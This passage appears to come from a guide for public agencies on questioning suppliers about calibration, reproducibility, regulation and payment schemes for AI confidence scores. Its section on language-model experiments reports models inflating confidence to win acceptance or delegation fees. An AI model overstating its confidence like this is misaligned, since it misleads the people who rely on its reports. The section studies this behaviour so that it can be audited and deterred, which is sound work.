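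The supplier should also list the inputs and describe the calculation, including the type of model and any recalibration. The OECD guidance also lists the software version, the settings and any preparation of the input, since developers measure a model's performance under particular settings. The agency can use this list to check whether the score uses a field it should not, such as nationality, although a postcode may carry much of the same information. Staff can recalculate a score by hand if the formula is short, but if the model is a network with billions of learned weights, knowing its type does little to explain why one case scored 0.91.

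The agency should ask about the recalibration cases as well as the training cases, because recalibration ties the score to how often predictions were right in one particular set of cases. It should ask who labelled those cases, when, and how the supplier selected them. It should also ask whether any test cases influenced the choice of model, which the OECD warns is very likely to make performance look better than it is. The answers can reveal an obvious mismatch, such as a coder recalibrated only on hospital workers, but they cannot confirm that the agency's cases resemble the supplier's.

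The agency should ask for test results as numbers of cases, broken down by group and by score band, with narrow bands around its threshold. Percentages alone can hide how few cases they are based on. Even full counts describe only the supplier's test. *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021), a guide from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), points out that accuracy figures are valid only for tasks in the same context and for new data from the same source.

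Every score is also valid only for a certain range of cases. QSAR specialists call this range the applicability domain, and the OECD expects developers to define it in enough detail for an assessor to tell whether a given substance is inside it. For an injury coder, the definition might cover languages, the length of descriptions and the edition of the code list. The score may not show that a case is outside the range. Some QSAR models look for fragments of a molecule known to cause harm, and the OECD warns that such a model may predict "no effect" merely because nobody trained it on the relevant fragment.

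A supplier can improve its accuracy figure by narrowing the range of cases it covers. If a coder is 98 per cent accurate within its range but only 60 per cent of the agency's cases are inside it, the figure does not apply to the other 40 per cent. The agency should therefore run a sample of its own cases through the supplier's range check and count how many pass.

Version records should identify everything that can change a score, including the model, the recalibration function and the code list. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a record for each prediction containing the input's identifier, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final outcome. The proposal is for the paper's own model, but the idea works for others. The agency would also need to keep the input itself and the score before recalibration.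 These records show when something changed, but to find out whether the change did any harm, the agency has to run the old and new versions on the same labelled cases.

The agency can test the records by choosing an old case and asking the supplier to reproduce its score. According to the OECD, an unexplained difference is a sign of lower reliability. A matching score shows that the records are complete enough to repeat the calculation, but not that the score is well calibrated. Language models can give different answers on different runs, so their suppliers should keep the original output and say how much variation to expect.

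Finally, the contract should let independent testers run cases they choose through the version the agency uses, and publish their findings. These tests can establish how the system performs on those cases, but they give much weaker evidence about cases nobody thought to include.

### A specimen request

The table shows a short request to the supplier of an injury coder, with two sets of invented answers.

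| Request | Inadequate answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Of which event is the score the probability? | It shows how confident our AI is. | That two experts, after discussion, would assign the same detailed occupation code. |
| How do you calculate it? | With proprietary deep learning. | We take the classifier's highest probability and apply temperature scaling with T = 1.8. The inputs are the job title, the injury description and the employer's industry. |
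| Which cases did you use for recalibration? | Millions of real-world records. | 4,000 reports from 2025, drawn at random from three states. We used none of them for training or testing. |
| How many test predictions scored from 0.88 to 0.92, and how many were right? Please give Spanish reports separately. | Our accuracy exceeds 97 per cent. | 1,200, of which 1,068 were right. Of these, 90 were in Spanish, and 70 of those were right. |
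| For which cases is the score not valid? | It works on any text. | Descriptions of fewer than three words, and languages other than English and Spanish. The software flags both. |
| How will we know about changes? | We improve the product continuously. | Each score carries a version number. We give 60 days' notice and run both versions on 1,000 cases that you choose. |
| Please reproduce the score for the attached case from March. | That version is no longer available. | The archived version gives 0.91 again. The log is attached. |
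| May a tester of our choice try the system? | An expert has already certified it. | Yes, on up to 5,000 cases a year, and the tester may publish the results. |

An answer can be adequate without being favourable. Overall, 89 per cent of the predictions in the band around 0.90 were right, about what the score implies. For Spanish reports the figure was 78 per cent, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so their scores are too high. The agency now knows that it should refer those reports or recalibrate their scores. The claim of 97 per cent accuracy could also be true of this system, but the agency would have learned nothing from it about Spanish reports or about scores near its threshold.

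### Source code and test results

Reading the source code can uncover faults that a test might miss, such as a rule that adds 0.1 to the score when a job title appears in a dictionary. The code shows how the program calculates the score from inputs and learned weights, but it cannot show that the score is calibrated, because calibration depends on how often the predictions are right, which varies with the cases.

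Suppose a supplier trains a yes-or-no model on cases of which half are yes, and its scores are calibrated there. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Because the odds started at 1 to 1, the evidence in such a case multiplies them by nine. An agency then uses the same model on cases of which one in ten is yes, so the odds start at 1 to 9. If yes cases and no cases otherwise look the same as before, the evidence again multiplies the odds by nine:

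1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 0.50.

The program still reports 0.90. Its code and weights are the same, so an inspector who read all of them would find no difference between the two uses.

Test results don't show how a system reaches its predictions. UNECE describes a system that seemed to predict patients' risk of pneumonia from X-ray images but had actually learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. The machine type was linked to the patient's condition because doctors used portable machines for patients in critical condition and sent the others to the radiology department.

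A model that recognises only the type of X-ray machine can pass a calibration test. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have portable X-rays, and 180 of those 200 are seriously ill, as are 40 of the other 800. The model could give the first group a 0.90 probability of serious illness and the second group 0.05. Both probabilities match the actual rates, and the model classifies 940 of the 1,000 patients correctly. If the hospital then starts using portable machines for everyone, every patient will score 0.90, although only 22 per cent are seriously ill.

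A tester can look for this kind of dependence without seeing the code. One method in the UNECE guide is to shuffle the values of one input among the cases and measure how much the errors increase. Another is to look for a small change that alters the prediction. UNECE's example is an injury report about someone who cut a finger while "chopping" something on a wooden board. A coder classifies the person as a cook, but replacing "chopping" with "carving" changes the classification to sculptor. These methods only find a dependence on something the tester thinks to vary, so it helps to know the inputs and where the training data came from.

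Performance evidence is often enough on its own when an agency uses a fixed version of a system for routine cases, tests it on a random sample of those cases, and keeps testing as new ones arrive. The sample should include enough cases from each group that matters, and errors should be easy to correct. A system that codes injury reports for official statistics can meet all these conditions. If it depends on an accidental feature of the reports and that feature changes, the continued testing should show a rise in errors before much harm is done.

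The agency needs to know more about the calculation when it cannot label a fair sample, when it expects conditions to change before it can test again, when a single error could be serious, or when it has to give reasons to the person affected. Even then, it might learn more about a large neural network from a list of inputs and a day of controlled tests than from reading the source code.

### The UNECE framework for statistical algorithms

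Statistical agencies have a framework of their own for choosing between algorithms, which the UNECE guide includes as a chapter. It has five dimensions:

- accuracy, or how close the results are to the true values
- explainability, or how far a person can understand the way the inputs lead to a prediction
- reproducibility
- timeliness, including the time it takes to develop a system and process the data
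- cost effectiveness, which UNECE defines as accuracy per unit of cost

UNECE recommends that agencies consider all five, especially when comparing machine learning with older methods. They should estimate the expected error on new data and train their models on data that represent the population. UNECE warns against using data only about women to predict men's income.

At a minimum, another person should be able to repeat the calculation with the same data and method and get the same result. When the data are confidential, UNECE suggests that someone in the agency who is independent of the original work should repeat it. Where possible, the agency should also check whether other suitable methods lead to similar conclusions.

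The framework suits an agency that builds its own system. An agency that buys one can ask the supplier about the same dimensions, but it also has to ask about calibration. The guide's list of common measures for classifiers includes accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, none of which shows whether predictions scored at 0.90 are correct 90 per cent of the time.

The framework came out of an international project that involved more than 120 participants from 23 countries and ended in 2020. It is advisory, and its authors call it a first attempt, intended to open a discussion.

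### The OECD principles for chemical hazard predictions

The OECD's member countries agreed five principles for validating QSAR models in 2004. A model should have:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the property it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its training data, how robust it is and how well it predicts new cases
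5. an explanation in terms of chemical or biological mechanisms, if possible

Regulators then found that a valid model could still produce predictions they could not accept. The 2023 framework therefore added four principles for each prediction. The input should be correct, the substance should be within the applicability domain, the prediction should be reliable, and the result should suit the regulatory purpose.

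The second set of principles is the most worth adopting. An agency can approve an automated coder once, based on its documents and tests, and still check each report for a garbled description or an unsupported language before accepting the code. A threshold on the confidence score covers only part of this check.

Assessors rate the uncertainty of each point on a checklist as low, medium or high. If the documents do not cover a point, they rate it high unless they have a good reason not to. Some points carry more weight than others, and a prediction is generally acceptable if its overall uncertainty is low or medium. To judge reliability, assessors check how well the model predicts known results for similar substances, preferably ones outside its training data. An agency could do the same for a doubtful occupation code by checking the system's record on similar job descriptions.

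A prediction also has to be certain enough to base a decision on. In the OECD's example, a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, so the regulator cannot use the prediction to decide. A calibrated confidence score just above an agency's acceptance threshold, such as 0.91 when the threshold is 0.90, is less of a concern if the agency based the threshold on costs, because accepting the case and referring it then cost about the same.

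For commercial models, the framework lets authorities decide how much detail they need about the training data. If the supplier does not publish the exact algorithm, authorities should still assess whatever information is available. Assessors who can run the software can reproduce a prediction without knowing the full algorithm, and may decide that this is enough for some purposes. The framework sets no pass marks. It also gives no further guidance on measuring how well a model predicts new cases, because the experts found no scientific consensus on the method.

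The current, second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a standard form for results that combine several predictions. Regulators already work in much this way. When the first edition appeared, the trade publication SpecialChem reported that it reflected how the European Chemicals Agency already assessed predictions under REACH, the EU's chemicals law. An international guideline on impurities in medicines requires both a model based on expert rules and a statistical model. In the United Kingdom, guidance from the Committee on Mutagenicity (COM) describes how assessors generally combine QSAR results with experimental data.

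### The FDA framework for AI evidence on medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a procedure for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). A company would take seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
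2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use with it.
3. Assess the risk of using the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Craven (2025) explains in *AI in drug development* that the risk in the third step combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. One of the draft's examples is a model that predicts which patients are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The risk is high because the model's prediction alone determines who goes home, and a patient sent home by mistake could die.

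If a model proves inadequate, the company can collect more evidence about it, change it, or reduce its influence by adding other evidence. An agency with an acceptance threshold could likewise reduce a coder's influence by requiring a second, independent system to agree before it accepts a code.

The procedure calls for evidence about a particular use, so approval for one purpose does not carry over to another. The FDA takes the same view of alternatives to animal testing, which include computer models. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports the FDA's caution that a method is not generally approved just because it appeared in an earlier review. A supplier that answers an agency's questions with a list of other government customers has not provided evidence about the agency's own use.

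The draft is not binding and is labeled "Not for implementation". In mid-2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* still listed it as awaiting a final version. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left, making the pace of the agency's AI policy uncertain. In the meantime, FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency have issued ten shared principles of good AI practice for drug development.

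### What the EU AI Act and US procurement rules require

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide some of this information. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups and describe the input or training data. They must cover planned changes and, where applicable, explain how users should interpret the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the supplier to state the system's accuracy figures and the metrics used.

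Neither article mentions calibration, so a supplier could report overall accuracy and leave out how often predictions with a score of 0.90 are correct. An agency can argue that it needs this figure to interpret the score, but writing the requirement into the contract would be safer. The Act does not give customers a right to source code. Market surveillance authorities can demand the code, but only if they need it to check compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient.

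These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The listed uses include many in policing, employment and public benefits. A system that only codes injury reports for statistics is probably not high-risk, so its buyer would have to rely on the contract.

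In the United States, the duties fall mainly on federal agencies, which pass them on to suppliers through contracts. Three memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget set the main rules:

| Memorandum | What it asks for | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards. | Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. |
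| M-25-22 | Contracts should let agencies monitor performance and require notice of new AI features. Suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. | It covers contracts from solicitations issued from about October 2025. |
| M-26-04 | Suppliers of language models must provide an acceptable-use policy, documentation such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to give feedback. | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. |

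High-impact AI is, roughly, AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. If an agency cannot see the code, model or data of such a system, M-25-21 requires the agency to test the system in another way. The agency can send queries and observe the output, or give the supplier test cases and get the results back. Sending queries is safer, because a supplier that has the test cases can adjust its system to them.

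None of the three memoranda sets a standard for confidence scores. According to the FDA's website (2026), US agencies now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, so searches for newer federal documents should include both terms.

### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers often reply that the details are trade secrets, but most of the specimen request does not involve any. A supplier can define the event, count the system's errors near the threshold and give notice of changes without revealing how to build a competing product. For the rest, the agency can sign a confidentiality agreement or send a reviewer to inspect the records on the supplier's premises. It can also have a third party test the system from outside, as the National Physical Laboratory did with face-search software for the British police.

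A drawback of confidential review is that outsiders have to trust a reviewer whose evidence they cannot see. The reviewer should at least publish the questions, methods, number of cases and conclusions.

Another objection is that people will game the system if they know how it works. This is a serious concern in fraud detection, where a claimant who knew the inputs could adjust a claim to get a lower score. It is a much weaker concern for an injury coder, because few people gain anything from the occupation code on a report. In either case, the supplier can give the information to the agency without making it public. The agency has a similar reason to keep its test cases secret from the supplier.

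It is fair to object to the extra work when the stakes are low. An independent test with 600 labelled cases takes 200 hours if two experts each spend ten minutes on every case. That is worthwhile if the system saves clerks a minute on each of 200,000 codes a year, or more than 3,300 hours, but not for a tool that sorts a few hundred emails. The FDA draft scales its demands to the risk of the model's use, and the OECD notes that regulators may ask for less reliability when they screen a whole database than when they assess one substance. Suppliers can also reduce the work by preparing one set of documents for all their customers, although each agency still has to test the system on its own cases.

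If a supplier refuses to answer a question, the agency can follow the OECD's rule and treat that point as highly uncertain. The agency's own tests may provide the missing information, for example by showing how often predictions with scores near the threshold are right. If they don't, the agency can use the predictions as suggestions for staff who decide every case themselves, or buy a different system. The agency can't rely on raising the threshold to solve the problem if it doesn't know how well the score ranks cases.

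## Keeping suppliers from inflating scores

A supplier that explains its score fully may still have a reason to inflate it. Suppose an agency pays 5 cents for each code it accepts without review and nothing for codes it sends to staff for review. If the supplier knows the threshold is 0.80, it earns 5 cents more by reporting 0.80 for a code that has a 0.75 chance of being right. A supplier paid a flat fee has a weaker incentive to inflate scores, because customers like systems that leave little work for their staff.

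Scores can become inflated without anyone intending it. A supplier may try several versions of its system and keep the one that gets the most codes accepted. A developer tuning for coverage could arrive at a multiplier like the one in the "firefighter/paramedic" example, which raised the score above the threshold. An agency that builds its own system runs the same risk if it judges the team by the share of cases the machine handles.

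### Paying for accuracy

The agency could charge the supplier a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the score and the outcome. If the true probability is p and the supplier reports r, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p).

The supplier's report does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p, so the supplier minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly. When the true probability is 0.75, the expected penalty is 0.1875 for an honest report and 0.19 for a report of 0.80.

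That difference of 0.0025 is all that discourages the overstatement. If acceptance is worth v to the supplier, in the same units as the penalty, then raising a report from p to the threshold t pays whenever

v > (t − p)².

With v at 0.01, the supplier gains 0.01 and loses 0.0025.

The basic result is more than a decade old. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) credits the model to Boutilier (2011), who studied an expert with a stake in the decision that a forecast leads to, and proposed a compensating payment to restore honesty. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that decision markets, where an organisation acts on traders' forecasts, can reward misreporting even if the scoring rule is proper. Chen and colleagues (2014) showed that to keep forecasts honest, the decision maker must choose every option with some nonzero probability, whatever the forecasts are, and adjust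 the scores for those probabilities. This method adjusts a reward that the decision maker pays. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is not available when the forecaster gains from the decision itself.

Lovén and Tarkoma add that the agency creates the conflict by trying to sort cases well. Suppose it accepted each case with a probability equal to its score. With v at 0.01, the supplier would raise every report by 0.005, as long as that did not take it above 1, and the agency could subtract 0.005. But the agency would also accept half of the cases that had an even chance of being wrong. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule that accepts all the good cases and none of the bad ones makes some misreporting worthwhile for the supplier.

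### Raising the threshold to allow for inflation

Suppose the agency wants to accept cases with a true probability of at least 0.80, and acceptance is worth 0.01 to the supplier. The supplier will then raise a report by up to 0.10, the square root of 0.01, to reach the threshold. A threshold of 0.80 therefore lets in cases with true probabilities from 0.70 upwards. If the agency sets the threshold at 0.90 instead, it gets the cases it wants:

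| True probability | Report with threshold at 0.80 | Outcome | Report with threshold at 0.90 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | referred | 0.65 | referred |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | accepted | 0.75 | referred |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | accepted | 0.90 | accepted |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | accepted | 0.95 | accepted |

At the higher threshold, the penalty for raising a score from 0.75 to 0.90 would be 0.0225, which is more than the supplier gains from acceptance. The penalty for raising a score from 0.85 to 0.90 is only 0.0025, so the supplier overstates the score of every case between 0.80 and 0.90. This does no harm if the agency uses the score only to decide whether to accept or refer a case, since it wanted to accept those cases anyway.

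Inflated scores do matter if anyone uses them for something other than deciding which predictions to accept. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.80 and 1. Half of the accepted cases then have a reported score of exactly 0.90, although only 85 per cent of those are right. Anyone who used the scores to estimate the error rate across all accepted cases would get 7.5 per cent, when the real rate is 10 per cent. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score that a clinician also reads, and conclude that such scores need correcting at the source.

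With the Brier score, the right threshold is the lowest true probability the agency wants to accept plus the square root of v. The agency can keep this threshold when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. Other scoring rules need a different calculation. In one of Lovén and Tarkoma's examples, the agency uses the logarithmic score and wants to accept cases with a true probability above 0.60, and v, the value of acceptance, is 0.04. The right threshold is 0.731. The Brier formula would give 0.80, and the agency would reject good cases.

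The agency therefore has to know its own cut-off, the scoring rule and the value of v. The last is the hardest to find out, and mistakes about it are expensive:

| Value of acceptance to the supplier | Right threshold for a cut-off of 0.80 | Lowest true probability accepted at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.0025 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.0625 | none | 0.65 |

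No threshold works in the last row. Reporting 1.00 for a case with a true probability of 0.75 adds only 0.0625 to the supplier's expected penalty, so even a threshold of 1.00 cannot keep that case out. With the Brier score, a suitable threshold exists only if v is at most (1 − 0.80)², or 0.04. With the logarithmic score, a suitable threshold always exists, because the penalty for reporting 1.00 and being wrong is infinite.

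The agency can still sort the cases in the last row by accepting only a random 64 per cent of reports of 1.00. This reduces the expected value of acceptance to 0.64 × 0.0625 = 0.04, so only cases at 0.80 or above are worth overstating. But it also sends 36 per cent of the good cases to reviewers.

A single threshold may also fail if acceptance is worth more for some cases than for others. If acceptance is worth 0.01 for short reports and 0.04 for long ones, the agency needs thresholds of 0.90 and 1.00 respectively. It can set both only if it can tell the short reports from the long ones and knows what acceptance is worth for each kind.

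The calculation also assumes that the supplier knows the true probabilities. If a system's score before any inflation is 0.80 for predictions that are right 70 per cent of the time, the supplier will raise the reported score to 0.90 and the agency will accept those predictions. The higher threshold allows for the supplier's incentive to inflate scores, but the agency still has to use labelled cases to correct ordinary overconfidence. Lovén and Tarkoma's model also covers only a single decision. They suggest that the threat of losing future business might make a supplier more honest, but leave that effect for later work.

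### Choosing the payments

A buyer can set part of v through its contract with the supplier. If it pays 5 cents for each accepted case and charges 5 dollars times the squared error, v is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, assuming the supplier gains nothing else from acceptance. Raising the charge to 20 dollars reduces v to 0.0025 and the right threshold to 0.85. The buyer still accepts the same cases, but the supplier overstates the scores of fewer of them, and by less.

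Even an honest supplier would be charged 45 cents on average for a case with a true probability of 0.90, so the contract needs a fixed payment per case to cover this. The charge should apply to referred cases too, or the supplier could avoid it by lowering its scores until the agency referred everything. If the agency labels only one accepted case in fifty, it should multiply the charge on the labeled cases by fifty to keep the same incentive. The supplier would then owe about 200 dollars for one wrong prediction scored 0.90, which a small supplier might refuse to risk.

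The simplest change is to pay suppliers the same fee for accepted and referred cases. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that honest reporting becomes the best policy if the forecaster is penalized for inaccuracy and also charged exactly what acceptance is worth to it. Equal fees have the same effect as that charge if a higher fee was the supplier's only gain from acceptance. But a supplier that expects high coverage to win it the next contract still has a reason to inflate its scores.

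Keeping the threshold secret may help for a while, but a supplier that sees which cases the agency accepts can soon work it out. The agency could instead draw a new threshold at random for each case. In the example, drawing it evenly between 0.85 and 0.90 selects the same cases as a fixed threshold of 0.90. A wider range works less well. With draws between 0.80 and 0.90, the supplier benefits from reporting a case at 0.78 as 0.83, and the agency accepts that case 30 per cent of the time, while it accepts a case at 0.82 only 70 per cent of the time.

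### Detecting inflated scores

A calibration check can reveal inflation, but the smaller the inflation, the more labelled cases the agency needs. Lovén, Do and colleagues prove that the number grows as one over the square of the inflation, unless the reports are close to 0 or 1. If the agency allows a chance e of a false alarm and the same chance of missing real inflation of size d, this many cases are enough:

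2 × ln(1/e) / d²

The formula covers the worst case, so it is conservative for high scores. The table uses an e of 5 per cent and compares the formula with a standard approximation for predictions reported at 0.90.

| True probability behind a report of 0.90 | Inflation | Cases by the formula | Cases by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 600 | 130 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 2,400 | 470 |
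| 0.89 | 0.01 | 59,900 | 10,200 |

All these cases must have the same or nearly the same reported score. An agency that reviews a few hundred accepted cases a year could notice scores inflated by 0.10 but would be very unlikely to detect inflation of 0.01. Scores of 1.00 are much easier to check because one error disproves them. If predictions reported as certain are really right 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including an error.

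The agency can also look for inflation without labels by checking whether scores cluster at the threshold. In the model, the supplier raises scores only as far as the threshold, so they pile up there. A cluster at a threshold of 0.90 doesn't prove inflation, because language models often state round numbers without any incentive to inflate. It is stronger evidence if the cluster moves when the agency changes the threshold. A supplier could hide the cluster by spreading the inflated scores above 0.90, but it would then incur larger accuracy penalties.

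### Experiments with language models

The threshold formula is a mathematical result. The relevant experiments used language models under artificial incentives and did not include commercial suppliers.

Lovén, Do and colleagues imitated tuning. They collected up to 32 answers from Qwen 2.5, a small open model, to each of 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. Each answer's score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A selection rule then kept the answer with the highest value of

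−(score − outcome)² + bonus, with the bonus added only if the score reached the threshold.

The researchers tried 540 combinations of bonus, threshold, number of answers and random seed. With no bonus, choosing from 32 answers halved the average Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the Brier score was 41 per cent worse than with none.

The selected scores also clustered just above the threshold. When the threshold was 0.70, the model's usual accuracy was below it on 72 questions. On those questions, 66 per cent of the selected scores were between 0.70 and 0.80 when there was a bonus, compared with 19 per cent when the researchers chose answers at random. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other open models and reached the same conclusions.

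The direction of these results is expected, because the rule rewarded scores for passing the threshold. Even the smallest bonus, 0.25, was enough to offset the penalty for an overstatement of 0.50, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak incentives. The rule also used the known right answers, and the inflation came from the rule favouring higher scores, not from any decision by the model to overstate. The experiment still fairly represents a supplier that generates many candidate versions and keeps those that do well on a mixture of accuracy and acceptance.

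Automatic training can have the same effect. Lovén, Do and colleagues prove that if a system tries reports spread evenly around the honest one, a training step raises its average report whenever acceptance earns any reward. With a sharp threshold, reports may stay honest if the training method makes only tiny changes, because a slightly higher score is less accurate and gains nothing unless it reaches the threshold.

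*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model chose what confidence to report. The model earned a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it, and the user could lose trust in it after failures. The researchers told the model whether its chance of success on each task was high or low. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it was likely to fail.

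The researchers then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions and had the model estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when they asked it directly and by 0.192 when fees were at stake. Of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 or more, 86.8 per cent were right without the incentive and 74.0 per cent with it. A threshold tested before the supplier has anything to gain may therefore admit about twice as many errors once the supplier does.

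This game had no payment for accuracy and no fixed threshold, so it does not test Lovén and Tarkoma's formula. It does suggest that correcting for exaggeration cannot undo all the damage. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a trusting user would lose 68 per cent of the benefit of delegating to an honest agent because of the model's reporting in the first version of the game. Of that loss, 71 per cent came from information missing from the reports, and even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could not recover that part.

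### Recalibration, audits and separate scorers

An agency that recalibrates the scores itself can undo inflation that preserves the ranking of cases, such as when a supplier turns every 0.70 into 0.80 and every 0.80 into 0.88. But if the supplier reports cases between 0.80 and 0.90 as 0.90 to reach the threshold, the agency can't tell them apart from their scores. Recalibration would give them all 0.85, assuming they are spread evenly across that range.

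Once the supplier knows which raw score converts to an accepted one after recalibration, it can inflate scores to reach that level. Recalibration is therefore most useful when the supplier cannot change the system afterwards without notifying the agency, and when the agency repeats the recalibration on fresh random samples.

Random audits deter inflation if the penalty is large enough. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, compare what a misreporting party gains if it succeeds with what it loses if an audit catches it. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the reports, misreporting stops paying when

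D × (V + L) ≥ V,

where D is the chance of detection, V is the gain and L is the penalty. If the gain is 5 cents and the agency detects 5 per cent of inflated reports, the penalty has to be at least 95 cents. If the agency audits 5 per cent of reports but spots only half of the inflated ones among them, it has to be at least 1.95 dollars.

Deciding what counts as detecting inflation is difficult. A wrong prediction scored 0.90 may have been scored honestly, since one in ten predictions with that score should be wrong. The agency can base penalties on the error rate over many cases, which requires the sample sizes above, or on facts it can check in a single case. For instance, it can rerun the documented calculation and see whether it gives the reported score. That would catch a supplier that altered scores by hand, but not one that had built the inflation into the documented method.

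Bańka and Chudziak's own test used checkable facts. One language model played a trader seeking approval for deals, and another played a risk manager who could check the trader's claims, such as that a deal was within the risk limit. They report that few bad deals got through at any level of auditing. Light audits may have been enough to deter the trader, but few bad deals would also have got through if the trader had seldom tried to mislead.

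The agency can also take the scoring away from the party that gains from acceptance. Lovén, Do and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one system chooses the answer and another, trained only for accuracy, estimates the chance that the answer is right. The second system isn't rewarded for acceptance, so it has no incentive to overstate that chance. The agency can therefore return the threshold to 0.80 without needing to know what acceptance is worth to the supplier.

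Their proof assumes that the separate scorer has as much information about each case as the system that chose the answer. An outside scorer given only the job description and the code may have less, and its mistakes matter most near the threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues show that halving the scorer's typical error halves the number of cases on the wrong side of the threshold, but cuts the average squared error to a quarter. A scorer can therefore have a good Brier score and still misplace many borderline cases.

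The scorer also has to stay independent. If the supplier chooses and pays the scorer, it can pick whichever one gives the highest scores. The agency should hire the scorer itself or build the scoring model with its own labelled cases. In either case, it should not judge whoever runs the scoring by how many predictions clear the threshold.

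## Explaining a score to the person it affects

Unlike an agency, which can question its supplier before signing a contract, a person harmed by a score usually learns of it only after the decision and then depends on legal rights to find out more. In the European Union, most of those rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

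### When producing a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

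In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-634/21 that SCHUFA's scoring is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the recipient "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU was concerned that OQ might otherwise get no explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain, because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, companies had until then believed that Article 22 did not apply if an employee made the final decision, as a bank employee did in OQ's case.

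An institution that applies a fixed threshold to a supplier's score draws on that score as strongly as possible. Suppose a city lends people the deposit on a rented flat, buys an estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, and automatically refuses anyone below 0.50. The supplier's scoring and the city's refusal probably both count as decisions, so each needs to fall under one of the exceptions. If the supplier only processes data on the city's behalf, the city is the "controller", the body responsible under the GDPR, and has to answer applicants itself. It therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide the necessary details.

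The CJEU did not say how often a recipient must follow the score for Article 22 to apply. A lender whose staff approve 2 in every 1,000 low-scoring applicants is close to the facts of the SCHUFA case, while one whose staff approve 300 in every 1,000 can argue that the score is only one factor among several. The effect on the person matters too. Article 22 is unlikely to apply when a statistical agency automatically accepts an occupation code for an injured worker, however strictly the agency follows its threshold, because the worker loses nothing by the decision.

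### The refused telephone contract

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a scoring company has to explain. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a telephone contract worth 10 euros a month. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not let her understand how the company had calculated the score.

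Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had complied, so CK went to court again. The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

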